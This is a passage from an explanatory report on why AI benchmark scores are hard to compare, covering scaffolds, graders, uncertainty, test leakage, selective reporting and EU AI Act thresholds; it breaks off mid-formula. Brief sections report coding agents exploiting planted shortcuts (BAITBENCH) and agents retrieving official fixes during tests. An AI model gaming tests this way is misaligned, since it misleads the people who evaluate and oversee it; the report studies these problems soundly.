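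Liu and Han object that nearly all such comparisons run each model and scaffold together only once, so nobody knows how much the score would have changed with the same scaffold. They reran models with nothing changed and used the difference between runs as a baseline. On the 45 hard repairs, changing the scaffold reversed the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. No scaffold was best for every model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found much the same for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Only one of six comparisons between scaffolds was statistically significant, and that difference was 1.7 points.

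Small tests make it harder to separate the effect of test settings from chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 points on a customer-service benchmark. But the test had only 15 tasks, so 27 points is a difference of four tasks, and the paper estimates the noise to be two tasks when the model attempts each task once.

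Scaffold choice can change even a strong model's score substantially. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collected coding scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. For the newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%, which may suggest that better models need less help. But Astra, a far stronger model than any of these, gained 36 points from a change of scaffold on ARC-AGI-3.

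A scaffold probably matters a lot when it removes something the task requires, such as a record of earlier reasoning, and little otherwise. That would explain why the effect varies between benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similar the rankings of the same models were under different scaffolds. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing. Both estimates are rough, but their 95% intervals don't overlap. A regulator can't know in advance whether the scaffold matters on a given benchmark, so it needs the developer to name the scaffold even if the choice often doesn't matter.

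There is less evidence about how scaffolds affect propensity. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measures how often coding agents exploit a shortcut that the testers planted. When the testers moved two models to a shared scaffold, GPT-5.4's rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%. With around 100 matched runs for each model, both changes could easily be due to chance.

In some customer-service benchmarks, the harness also includes a second language model that plays the customer. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an experiment in which replacing that model changed agents' success rates by up to 9 points, even though the model under test stayed the same.

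### Graders and wrong answer keys

Ansari and colleagues recruited physicists to recheck six physics benchmarks, and their results suggest that grading can matter more than any other setting. One question in PHYBench asks for the tension in a rope around three balls. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball, and the answer key gave (√6/18)P. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 shows that the two are equal, but the automatic grader compared how the expressions were written and gave the model zero.

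The model's score rose from 26.5% to 90.2% after the physicists removed 13 flawed questions from a sample of 100 and the team changed the grading. Removing the questions could have raised the score only to about 30%, so most of the gain must have come from the change in grading.

The gain on another benchmark, HLE-Physics, is harder to interpret. The score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. If the model had scored nothing on the 86 removed questions, removing them would by itself have raised its score to about 82%. The physicists looked for flaws only among questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so their deletions were likely to help it. They were right to remove bad questions, but a balanced audit would also check questions that the model appeared to get right.

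Two competent groups got very different scores for the same model on CritPt, a set of research-level problems. Artificial Analysis reported 32.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol on 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues got 82.6% on 56 of them before changing the wording. They had no access to the official answers, so their physicists worked out their own. They attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. They may well be right, but outsiders can't confirm it because Artificial Analysis doesn't publish results for each problem.

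The answer key can also be wrong. In TheoPhysEval, Chandra and colleagues initially thought that Astra had failed several problems besides the one it finally missed. They checked with the experts who had written those problems, and the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every case, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution.

Errors in the answer key lower strong models' scores the most. If the key is wrong on five of fifty problems, a perfect model scores 90%, while a weak model that would have failed those five anyway loses nothing. These errors make the best models look closer to the rest than they are, and can make a dangerous ability look weaker than it is.

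Many benchmarks use a language model as the grader, and two graders may disagree. On one family of tasks in *BAITBENCH*, one grader flagged cheating in 11.7% of runs and another in 21.0%. A developer can reveal this problem by reporting how often its graders agree beyond what chance would produce. *Measurement Without Validity* surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no such figure.

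### What developers disclose about elicitation

Some developers try hard to draw out a model's ability but don't describe their efforts. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, compared what eight developers had disclosed about this work, called elicitation, with what the EU's Code of Practice asks for. The last column of the table covers "helpful-only" versions, which developers train not to refuse so that refusals don't interfere with measuring ability.

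| Developer and model | Repeated attempts | Scaffold and tools | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 in a virology test | Reported for hacking and weapons tests | Reported for weapons tests |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 12 in hacking tests | Tools reported for hacking tests; scaffolds used "where relevant" | Used, but in unspecified tests |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 in hacking tests | Reported for hacking, AI research and deception tests | None listed |
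| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | No mention | No mention | No mention |

The five companies in the last row may have done careful work that they didn't describe. But readers can't tell whether a low hacking score from one of them means that the model is weak or that the testers didn't try very hard.

Even the detailed disclosures don't make scores comparable, because the companies allowed such different numbers of attempts. A model with a 10% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt would score 41% with 5 attempts, 72% with 12 and more than 99% with 50. A table of such scores would mostly reflect how many attempts each company allowed.

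### The tested model and the product

ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI says that it first tested GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark without production safeguards, and that the model scored 100%. Testing without safeguards is a sensible way to measure ability, since a determined attacker may find a way around them, but the score doesn't show what an ordinary ChatGPT user could get the model to do.

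The dispute over election answers is an example. NPR also reported on a study of seven chatbots that Dewey Square Group, a consulting firm, ran for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny, 13.9% of the October answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

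Anthropic replied that part of the study had used its API, the interface through which developers send questions directly to the model, so some of Claude's safeguards might not have been active. The objection is fair in principle, because voters use the app, which gives the model Anthropic's own instructions. The nonprofit answered that it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and the website and found them similar.

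If that comparison is sound, the objection is weak. But the comparison was internal, so readers can't see how many questions it covered or how close the "comparable" results were. Either side could easily settle the matter by running the same questions through both routes on the same day and publishing the answers.

Anthropic had also tested its models on the midterms, using more than 600 prompts, and reported that Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95% of the time. These figures don't contradict the nonprofit's, because they measure how often the models searched, and a model can search and still give the wrong registration deadline.

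Products also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently updated Claude's default instructions on its website to improve how Claude responds to requests for voting advice. A score from before the change applies to a product that voters can no longer use, even if the model's name and version are the same.

The gap widens when a company uses the model in a very different setting, such as a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on everyday situations, first as text and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text. When controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Such failures often happened because the models misunderstood their surroundings. The researchers designed the situations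 to provoke failures, so the 30% figure doesn't estimate how often this would happen in homes, but it does show that a text score can't replace a test of the robot.

### Chance and the standard error

Two parties could agree on every setting and still get different scores, because a model may answer the same question differently each time and because another set of questions would have been a little easier or harder. For a score that is a proportion, such as the share of attempts that succeed, the usual estimate of the standard error is

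√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the proportion and n is the number of attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 humanoid episodes, so the standard error is √(0.61 × 0.39/100), or about 0.049. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, from about 51% to 71%.

Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many attempts. NVIDIA gives the example of a robot that succeeds in 90% of 70 trials, where the 95% interval runs from 80.5% to 95.9%. Narrowing it to about two percentage points each way takes 1,030 trials.

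The formula is also unreliable near 0% and 100%. For Astra's 49 out of 50 in TheoPhysEval, it gives an interval that extends past 100%. An exact method gives about 89% to 99.9%, so the result is compatible with a model that fails one such problem in ten.

A more serious problem with the humanoid interval is that its formula treats the 100 episodes as independent, but they consist of ten tasks with ten episodes each. Astra succeeded every time at the toy piano, the abacus and the conveyor, never at the laundry, and in 31 of the 60 episodes of the other six tasks. A tenth failure at laundry is almost no evidence about whether the robot could make a bed.

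For estimating how Astra would do at household and industrial tasks in general, there are only ten observations, one success rate for each task. The standard error is then the standard deviation of those ten rates divided by √10. That is at least 9.9 points however the 31 remaining successes are distributed, about double the simple figure, and the interval becomes at least 42% to 80%. A reader who cares only about these ten tasks can use a narrower interval than the simple one, at most about 53% to 69%, because chance in the choice of tasks no longer matters. All three intervals come from the same 61 successes, so a report that gives "plus or minus ten points" also needs to say what it is generalising to.

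The headline score also depends on whether unfinished tasks earn partial credit. Artificial Analysis gives partial credit and scores Astra at 71.0. Someone who mistakes this for a success rate will overestimate how often the robot succeeds by ten percentage points.

### Comparing two models

*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a 2024 paper by Evan Miller of Anthropic, shows that standard errors which allow for clusters of related questions, such as several about one reading passage, can be more than three times as large as those that treat every question as independent. Miller also recommends comparing models question by question.

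Suppose model A scores 80% and model B 76% on the same 500 questions. A reader who has only the two totals would calculate a standard error of about 2.6 points for the four-point difference, which could therefore be due to chance. Now suppose the developer also releases the result for each question, showing that A alone solved 30, B alone solved 10, and the two models had the same result on the rest. The questions on which they agree don't favour either model, so the standard error falls to about 1.3 points, and A is very probably better.

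This paired comparison can also show that a gap between two scores is weaker evidence than it looks. In TheoPhysEval with web search, Astra solved 49 problems (98%) and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 (92%). Astra solved every problem that Opus did, plus three more. If the two models were equally good, three disagreements would all favor the same model a quarter of the time.

Liu and Han calculated that their own tests would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time with 45 tasks, but would detect a difference of about five points four times in five with 445 tasks. They also cite an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues in which scores from ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6 points, depending on the setup. Many improvements that developers announce are smaller than this variation.

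Despite Miller's advice, many reports still give a score with no measure of uncertainty. ARC Prize's table for Astra lists twelve scores and their costs but no intervals, so readers can't tell whether the standard scaffold's drop from 35.2% with no reasoning to 17.5% with a little is a real effect. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent once in each condition to save money, and they ask readers to keep the uncertainty in mind. Liu and Han point out that a recent benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, gave no intervals or statistical tests. NVIDIA says that most published robot benchmarks don't include enough trials to tell two systems apart. These are only examples, but officials will often find that a score comes without a usable interval.

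### The settings a reader needs

A developer can disclose nearly everything that matters here without revealing a test question, so the need to keep questions secret is a poor excuse for leaving it out. To interpret a score, a reader needs at least:

- **Model:** the exact version, the date of the test, the reasoning setting, and whether the developer removed any safeguards or refusals.
- **Route:** whether the test used the API or the finished product, and what standing instructions the model had.
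- **Questions:** the version of the benchmark, the number of questions, and how many the tester dropped or repaired, and why.
- **Prompt:** the instructions and any worked examples, or a close description if the wording is sensitive.
- **Attempts:** the number for each question, and whether the score is an average, a best result or something else.
- **Limits:** the caps on tokens, steps and time, and the share of attempts that hit them.
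- **Tools and scaffold:** the name and version of the scaffold, any changes for the test, and whether the model could reach the internet.
- **Grader:** the rule or model that marked the answers, how often it agreed with people, and who checked the answer key.
- **Uncertainty:** the number of full runs, the standard error, and the groups of related questions it allows for.
- **Individual results:** a pass or fail for each question, under a code number if the question is secret, so that others can make paired comparisons.

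## How test leakage and selective reporting inflate results

A developer can honestly disclose all these settings and still publish an inflated score. The model's training data may have included the test questions, or the developer may have run many tests and published only the best result. A reader can't detect either problem from the score.

### How questions reach the training data

Contamination usually starts when researchers post a benchmark's questions and answers online for others to use. People copy the questions into papers, forum threads and study sites, and developers pick up the copies when they collect web pages in bulk for training. Some material was online before the benchmark existed. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from bugs that programmers had already fixed in public, so both the problems and the solutions were online.

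*Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched large collections of training text for benchmark questions. In one widely used collection, it found 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

Test questions can also leak through another model's output. Yang, Chiang and colleagues found benchmark items in training data generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, 2023). A developer that trains on such data may contaminate its model without downloading the test.

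### Copies, paraphrases and practice

A paraphrased test question in the training data can inflate a model's score nearly as much as an exact copy. Yang and colleagues showed that a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, could match GPT-4's scores after training on reworded test questions. Developers commonly filter training data by searching for strings of text that match test questions, but such filters missed questions that had been reworded or translated.

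Training on similar tasks is harder to judge. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three problems in the style of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next problem, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern. But students also get good at problems by practising thousands of them, and the score is still useful to a buyer who wants a model for exactly that kind of problem. It misleads people who take it as evidence of mathematical reasoning in general. A developer could train on 10,000 similar problems and truthfully state that its training data contained no test questions.

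### Ways to detect leakage

The oldest way to check for leakage is to search the training data for long strings of words from the test, then rescore the model on the questions that don't match. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). On a quarter of the benchmarks, the search flagged more than half of the questions, but removing them usually changed the score negligibly. OpenAI concluded that either the search flagged far too much or contamination had little effect. The first explanation is plausible because the training data can contain the Wikipedia passage that a question is about without containing the answer. Text searches also miss paraphrases, and outsiders can't search a private training set.

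Benchmark creators can also put a unique string of random characters, often called a canary, in their files. Model developers can then filter out any document containing the string. If a model can reproduce the string, it has almost certainly trained on such a document. The method takes almost no effort, but it fails when someone copies the questions without the string or a developer doesn't filter.

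Outsiders can instead hide part of a question and ask the model to fill the gap. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) used this method on six models and flagged an average of 72.5% of the MMLU questions it sampled. This is weaker evidence of memorisation than the paper claims, because a partial match may only show that the model can guess what sort of thing belongs in the gap. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate of partial matches, 76.6%, but never recalled a missing word exactly.

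A parallel test gives better evidence. Researchers write new questions of the same type and difficulty, which the model can't have seen, and compare its scores on the old and new sets. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K with 1,205 newly commissioned problems. Scores were up to 8% lower on the new problems. Several model families, including Phi and Mistral, showed signs of overfitting to the old test, while Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed few or none.

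GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. For a model that scores around 80%, the standard error of the difference between two scores on tests of this size is about 1.6 points. An eight-point gap is therefore far too large to attribute to chance, but chance could explain a two-point gap.

The leading models' good result on school arithmetic doesn't show that their scores on harder tests are free of inflation from leakage. Leakage adds most to a score on questions that the model couldn't otherwise solve, and a model that can solve nearly any school arithmetic problem gains almost nothing from remembering the answers.

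### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, eighteen months after creating the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

Engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests required a function named get_annotation, but the task description didn't mention that name. If those 82 tasks can't be passed without having seen the tests or solutions, a model that hadn't seen them couldn't score above about 84%. The best published score was then 80.9%, so a much higher score would have been a reason to suspect leakage.

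OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced details of some official repairs, and Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI published examples but did not report how often this happened, so its audit shows that leakage reached models from three developers but not how much it raised their scores.

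Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated the effect by disguising the software. They reworded the task, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code and rewrote the part near the fault, all without changing what the program did. A class called QuerySet, for example, might become LedgerSuite. The four models they tested scored 6.0 to 14.4 points lower on the disguised tasks.

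The disguise might simply make the work harder, so Chen and colleagues also applied it to tasks newer than the models. On those tasks, the models needed more steps but succeeded about as often. This is good evidence that familiarity explains much of the drop on the older tasks. But some of that familiarity is legitimate, because programmers use Django, one of the projects in the benchmark, and a model familiar with Django is more useful to them.

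The task itself can also leak the solution. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier manual check in which 32.67% of successful repairs had the solution in the fault report or its comments. A model can use a solution supplied with the task even if it has no memory of the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation, estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

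### Answers found during the test

An agent with web access can find an answer that was never in its training data. Naman Jain of Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, used an agent to audit attempts at SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 Max solved, the model had retrieved the official fix instead of working one out. When Cursor hid the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor had no obvious commercial reason to publish the drop in its own model's score, which makes the audit more credible.

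The effect on Opus was also much smaller than one might expect from the 63% figure. If the model had failed every task where it looked up the repair, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It evidently could have solved most of those tasks anyway.

Research agents, which search the web and write up what they find, have the same problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested one on six medical benchmarks. For nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions, the agent came across a page containing the answer. In a subset that made up most of these questions, it answered 97.5% correctly.

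Wang and colleagues put the largest inflation at about 4%, on 149 questions from a harder benchmark. This seems to be the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its 20.8% on questions where it found no benchmark-related page. But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which can explain at most two points of the difference. The rest may be because the two groups of questions differ in difficulty.

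### Choosing what to report

Selective reporting can make a model look better than its rivals even if no test answers have leaked and every published number is correct. Suppose two equally good models are tested on twenty benchmarks. Each will probably lead on about ten, and each developer can publish only the results where its own model leads. A developer can also choose more flattering settings, as with Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, or compare its model with last year's competitors and leave out the one released last week.

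Developers sometimes have good reasons to leave out a benchmark. OpenAI did when it dropped SWE-bench Verified, and it published its audit so that others could judge those reasons. Without an explanation, readers can't tell whether a developer stopped trusting a test or has fallen behind competitors on it.

Selective reporting is harder to spot when it involves private model variants. Near the end of development, a company typically has several candidate models with slightly different training. It may test all of them, release the one with the best score and quote that score. Even if the candidates are equally good, the best score will be too high on average, because the company has picked the model that chance helped most.

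The size of this effect depends on the number of variants and the standard error. With ten equally good variants and independent errors, the best score is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the variants' true accuracy. If that accuracy is 60% on a 500-question test, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or 2.19 percentage points, so the best score overstates accuracy by about 3.4 points on average.

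The errors usually aren't independent, because all the variants answer the same questions. If the test happens to contain many questions that suit this family of models, every variant's score goes up together. Picking the highest score takes advantage only of luck that differs between variants. If the errors of every pair of variants have correlation ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The table applies this to the same test.

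| Variants tested | Expected excess, independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 27 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

Although the shared luck doesn't raise the winner's score on average, it can make any particular score too high or too low, so the ordinary standard error still has to allow for it.

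Outsiders rarely know how strongly the variants' scores are correlated, and it can be easy to measure the wrong correlation. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, compared five variants of a small Qwen model on MMLU and GSM8K. Over all the questions together, the correlation was 0.90. But the score they studied was a plain average of the two benchmarks, so most of the chance variation came from GSM8K, which has less than a tenth as many questions as MMLU. The variants agreed much less on GSM8K, and the correlation between their average scores was 0.46. With ten variants, using 0.46 instead of 0.90 raises the expected excess in the best score from about 0.5 to 1.1 standard errors.

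In practice the variants also differ in quality, so a company that picks the highest-scoring one will tend to pick a better model. The part of the gain that comes from better quality is real, and users benefit from it.

### The Leaderboard Illusion and Llama 4

Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena) is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that some companies were testing many private variants of their models on the site. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Companies didn't have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release.

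Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that this gap is ordinary statistical noise. Each rating had a 95% interval of roughly 21 points either way, so two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a company exploits this noise when it submits several variants and keeps the best. With two identical copies, the higher rating would be about 6 points too high on average.

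The two sides disagree much more about the effect of many variants. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena replies that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, a value the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain disappears as new votes come in.

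LMArena's estimate seems closer to the effect of luck alone, and LMArena is right that new votes correct the error. A fixed benchmark has no such correction. Rerunning the winning variant on the same 500 questions removes some of the luck, but not the part that comes from those questions happening to suit it.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena also denies favouring large companies and says it accepts as many variants from any developer as its systems can handle.

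The Llama 4 case was simpler. Meta advertised second place on the Arena for its Maverick model, but an "experimental" version tuned to please human voters had earned that rank. It tended to give long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. The standard version, which Meta had released to the public, later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Neighbouring models often had nearly the same rating, so the difference in ratings was smaller than a thirty-place drop suggests. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised.

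Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained on test sets. Months later Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, which reports the interview, notes that LeCun had had almost no involvement in the company's language models since the first Llama. His account fits what happened on the Arena, but it doesn't independently prove that the same thing happened on other tests.

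The Arena has since tightened its rules in several steps:

- In May 2025, LMArena (2025) began marking a score as provisional if more than ten models had been in private testing in parallel, until 2,000 new votes came in after release.
- In September 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), it introduced a "preliminary" tag for any model that it had tested anonymously before release.
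- By April 2026, a developer that wanted a score for an early release had to confirm in writing that the tested model was identical to the one it would release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that the site will remove a model if the two differ.

The written confirmation deals with what Meta did. But under its more recent policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena still lets developers test several variants and sends them the results privately. It hasn't adopted Singh and colleagues' main recommendation, which was to publish every variant's score permanently, so readers can't tell whether a listed model was the only candidate or the best of thirty.

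### Who owns the questions

A developer may also have paid for the test. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced in November 2024. Epoch AI kept nearly all the problems private to prevent contamination. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, whereas earlier models had solved fewer than 2%. Epoch AI did not disclose until around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

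OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known about its role. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch AI should have been more open, and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was holding some back to check OpenAI's results independently.

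There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, but that doesn't show that the first score came from leaked answers. OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model, probably with more computing power, on a somewhat different set of problems.

A company that promises not to train on a test's questions can still benefit from seeing them. It can learn which kinds of problem appear, then adjust its scaffold and choose among its model variants to suit them. OpenAI could do this with FrontierMath, a private test, but rivals without access could not.

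### Whether rankings survive

Defenders of benchmarks often argue that inflated scores can still put models in the right order. If leakage adds five points to every model's score, the best model still comes first. Some evidence supports this. *MathConstruct* (2025) compared 12 models on its original maths problems and on reworded versions. Only o1-mini did noticeably worse on the reworded ones, by about four points, and its rank didn't change. The difference wasn't statistically significant after allowing for the number of models, and the problems were new enough that the researchers expected little leakage. In Jain's audit, Opus stayed ahead of Composer after Cursor closed the leaks.

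But this only works if leakage adds similar amounts to each score, or if the gaps between models are large. On the disguised coding tasks, one model lost 6.0 points and another 14.4, so leakage that uneven could reverse the order of two models up to eight points apart. Leakage also affected model families unevenly on the school arithmetic test. Even in Jain's audit, the gap between the two models grew from 12 points to 19, which would matter to a buyer deciding whether Opus was worth a higher price.

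Many close rankings mean little even without leakage. Yang and Chen found that in 391 of 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, the lead was too small to be statistically significant, even before accounting for private variants. Rankings are therefore reasonable for telling strong models from weak ones, but poor for deciding between the top three.

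Even if leakage leaves the ranking of models unchanged, it can cause errors in uses that depend on the score itself. A legal threshold set at 70% gives the wrong result if leakage raises a model's score from 62% to 72%. Leakage can be more dangerous in a safety benchmark, because a model trained on the benchmark's 5,000 harmful requests may refuse all of them but comply with a new one.

### What a disclosure rule could fix

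A fixed list of tests would stop developers from choosing only the benchmarks they win. A ban on omissions would also cover private variants, but the law would have to say which results count. Developers test many unfinished versions during training, and a report that included them all would be too long to be useful. A more practical rule would cover every finished candidate the developer considered releasing. If the developer also had to report each candidate's result on each question, outsiders could estimate the number of variants and how correlated their results are, then work out how much to discount the winner's score.

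A rule could easily require developers to disclose who paid for a benchmark and who has seen its questions, which would have taken only two sentences for FrontierMath.

Contamination is harder to regulate than selective reporting. Only the developer can search its own training data, so requiring it to search for test questions and report what it finds would give readers information they can't get elsewhere. But a developer that searches carefully will find more leaks than one that barely looks, so it will seem worse. The rule would need to specify the search method, and even then the search wouldn't catch every paraphrased question or reveal much about training on similar tasks.

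Disclosing the questions themselves can also make contamination worse. *The Benchmark Ceiling* presents a model in which a question's value for telling the best AI systems apart is proportional to 1 − z, where z runs from 0 for a question that nobody has seen to 1 for one that is fully exposed. In this model, a question with a z of 0.5 has half the value of an unseen question of the same difficulty.

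Publishing even a few questions at a time can eventually expose most of a test. The samples that the EU's Code of Practice requires go only to the AI Office, but if developers had to publish five random questions from a 500-question test in each report, about 63% of the questions would be public after 100 reports.

A fixed list of tests would also give developers more reason to train for those tests, and the questions would have years to spread across the web. The list could also go out of date quickly. If a law had followed OpenAI's advice in February 2026 and required SWE-bench Pro, by July it would have been requiring a test that OpenAI no longer recommended. An agency could avoid this by revising the list every few months, but scores from different years would then be harder to compare.

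## Using benchmark scores as legal thresholds

A disclosure rule leaves readers to interpret a benchmark score, whereas a legal threshold gives a developer extra duties if its model reaches a set score, but not if the model falls just short. The EU has gone furthest in using benchmarks this way. The AI Act lets the European Commission use them to classify models as posing systemic risk, and a 2025 study for the Commission's research centre offers a formula for doing so.

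### Where benchmarks enter the AI Act

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities". Officials are to judge this with technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks", but the Act does not specify a benchmark or a score. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever those models improve.

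The Act also has a much simpler test. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That figure is still in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of July 2026. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that they will meet it, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. Computation suits this deadline because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas a benchmark score requires a model to test.

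But computation is only a rough guide to ability, because better training data or a better algorithm can produce a stronger model with the same number of operations. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, therefore says that regulators should adjust the threshold over time and supplement it with benchmarks. It also says that these should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. This standard is demanding because a test may predict a model's scores on other tests without predicting much about risk.

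The Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ operations within months.

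Benchmarks can already affect a model's status in two situations. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer whose model exceeds the computation threshold may contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria it must consider, listed in Annex XIII (reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu), include the model's size, training data, number of users, and "benchmarks and evaluations" of its capabilities. The annex gives no weights for these criteria, so two officials could reach different decisions from the same scores.

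### A formula for high-impact capabilities

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) try to replace some of that discretion with a calculation in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They present their numbers as a demonstration, and the study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

They start with a basket of well-known tests. Each test should measure general ability, be public and unsaturated, and cost no more than about $1,000 or three days of one skilled person's time to run. Their suggested basket has six tests, but their worked example uses four:

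- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU with ten options per question;
- GPQA-diamond, a selection of 198 difficult questions from GPQA;
- MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a set of competition maths problems;
- HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

The other two are small subsets of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-Bench, which test agents on software repair and machine-learning engineering.

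Hobbhahn and his co-authors ran the four tests on 33 models. They first standardised the results, which means subtracting the average score on each test and dividing by the spread of scores on it. Otherwise a test on which models differ widely would dominate the result. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most between models. If models that are good at one test tend to be good at the others, this sum, called the first principal component, roughly measures what the tests have in common. For a model with score xᵢ on test i, it is

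index = Σ cᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ,

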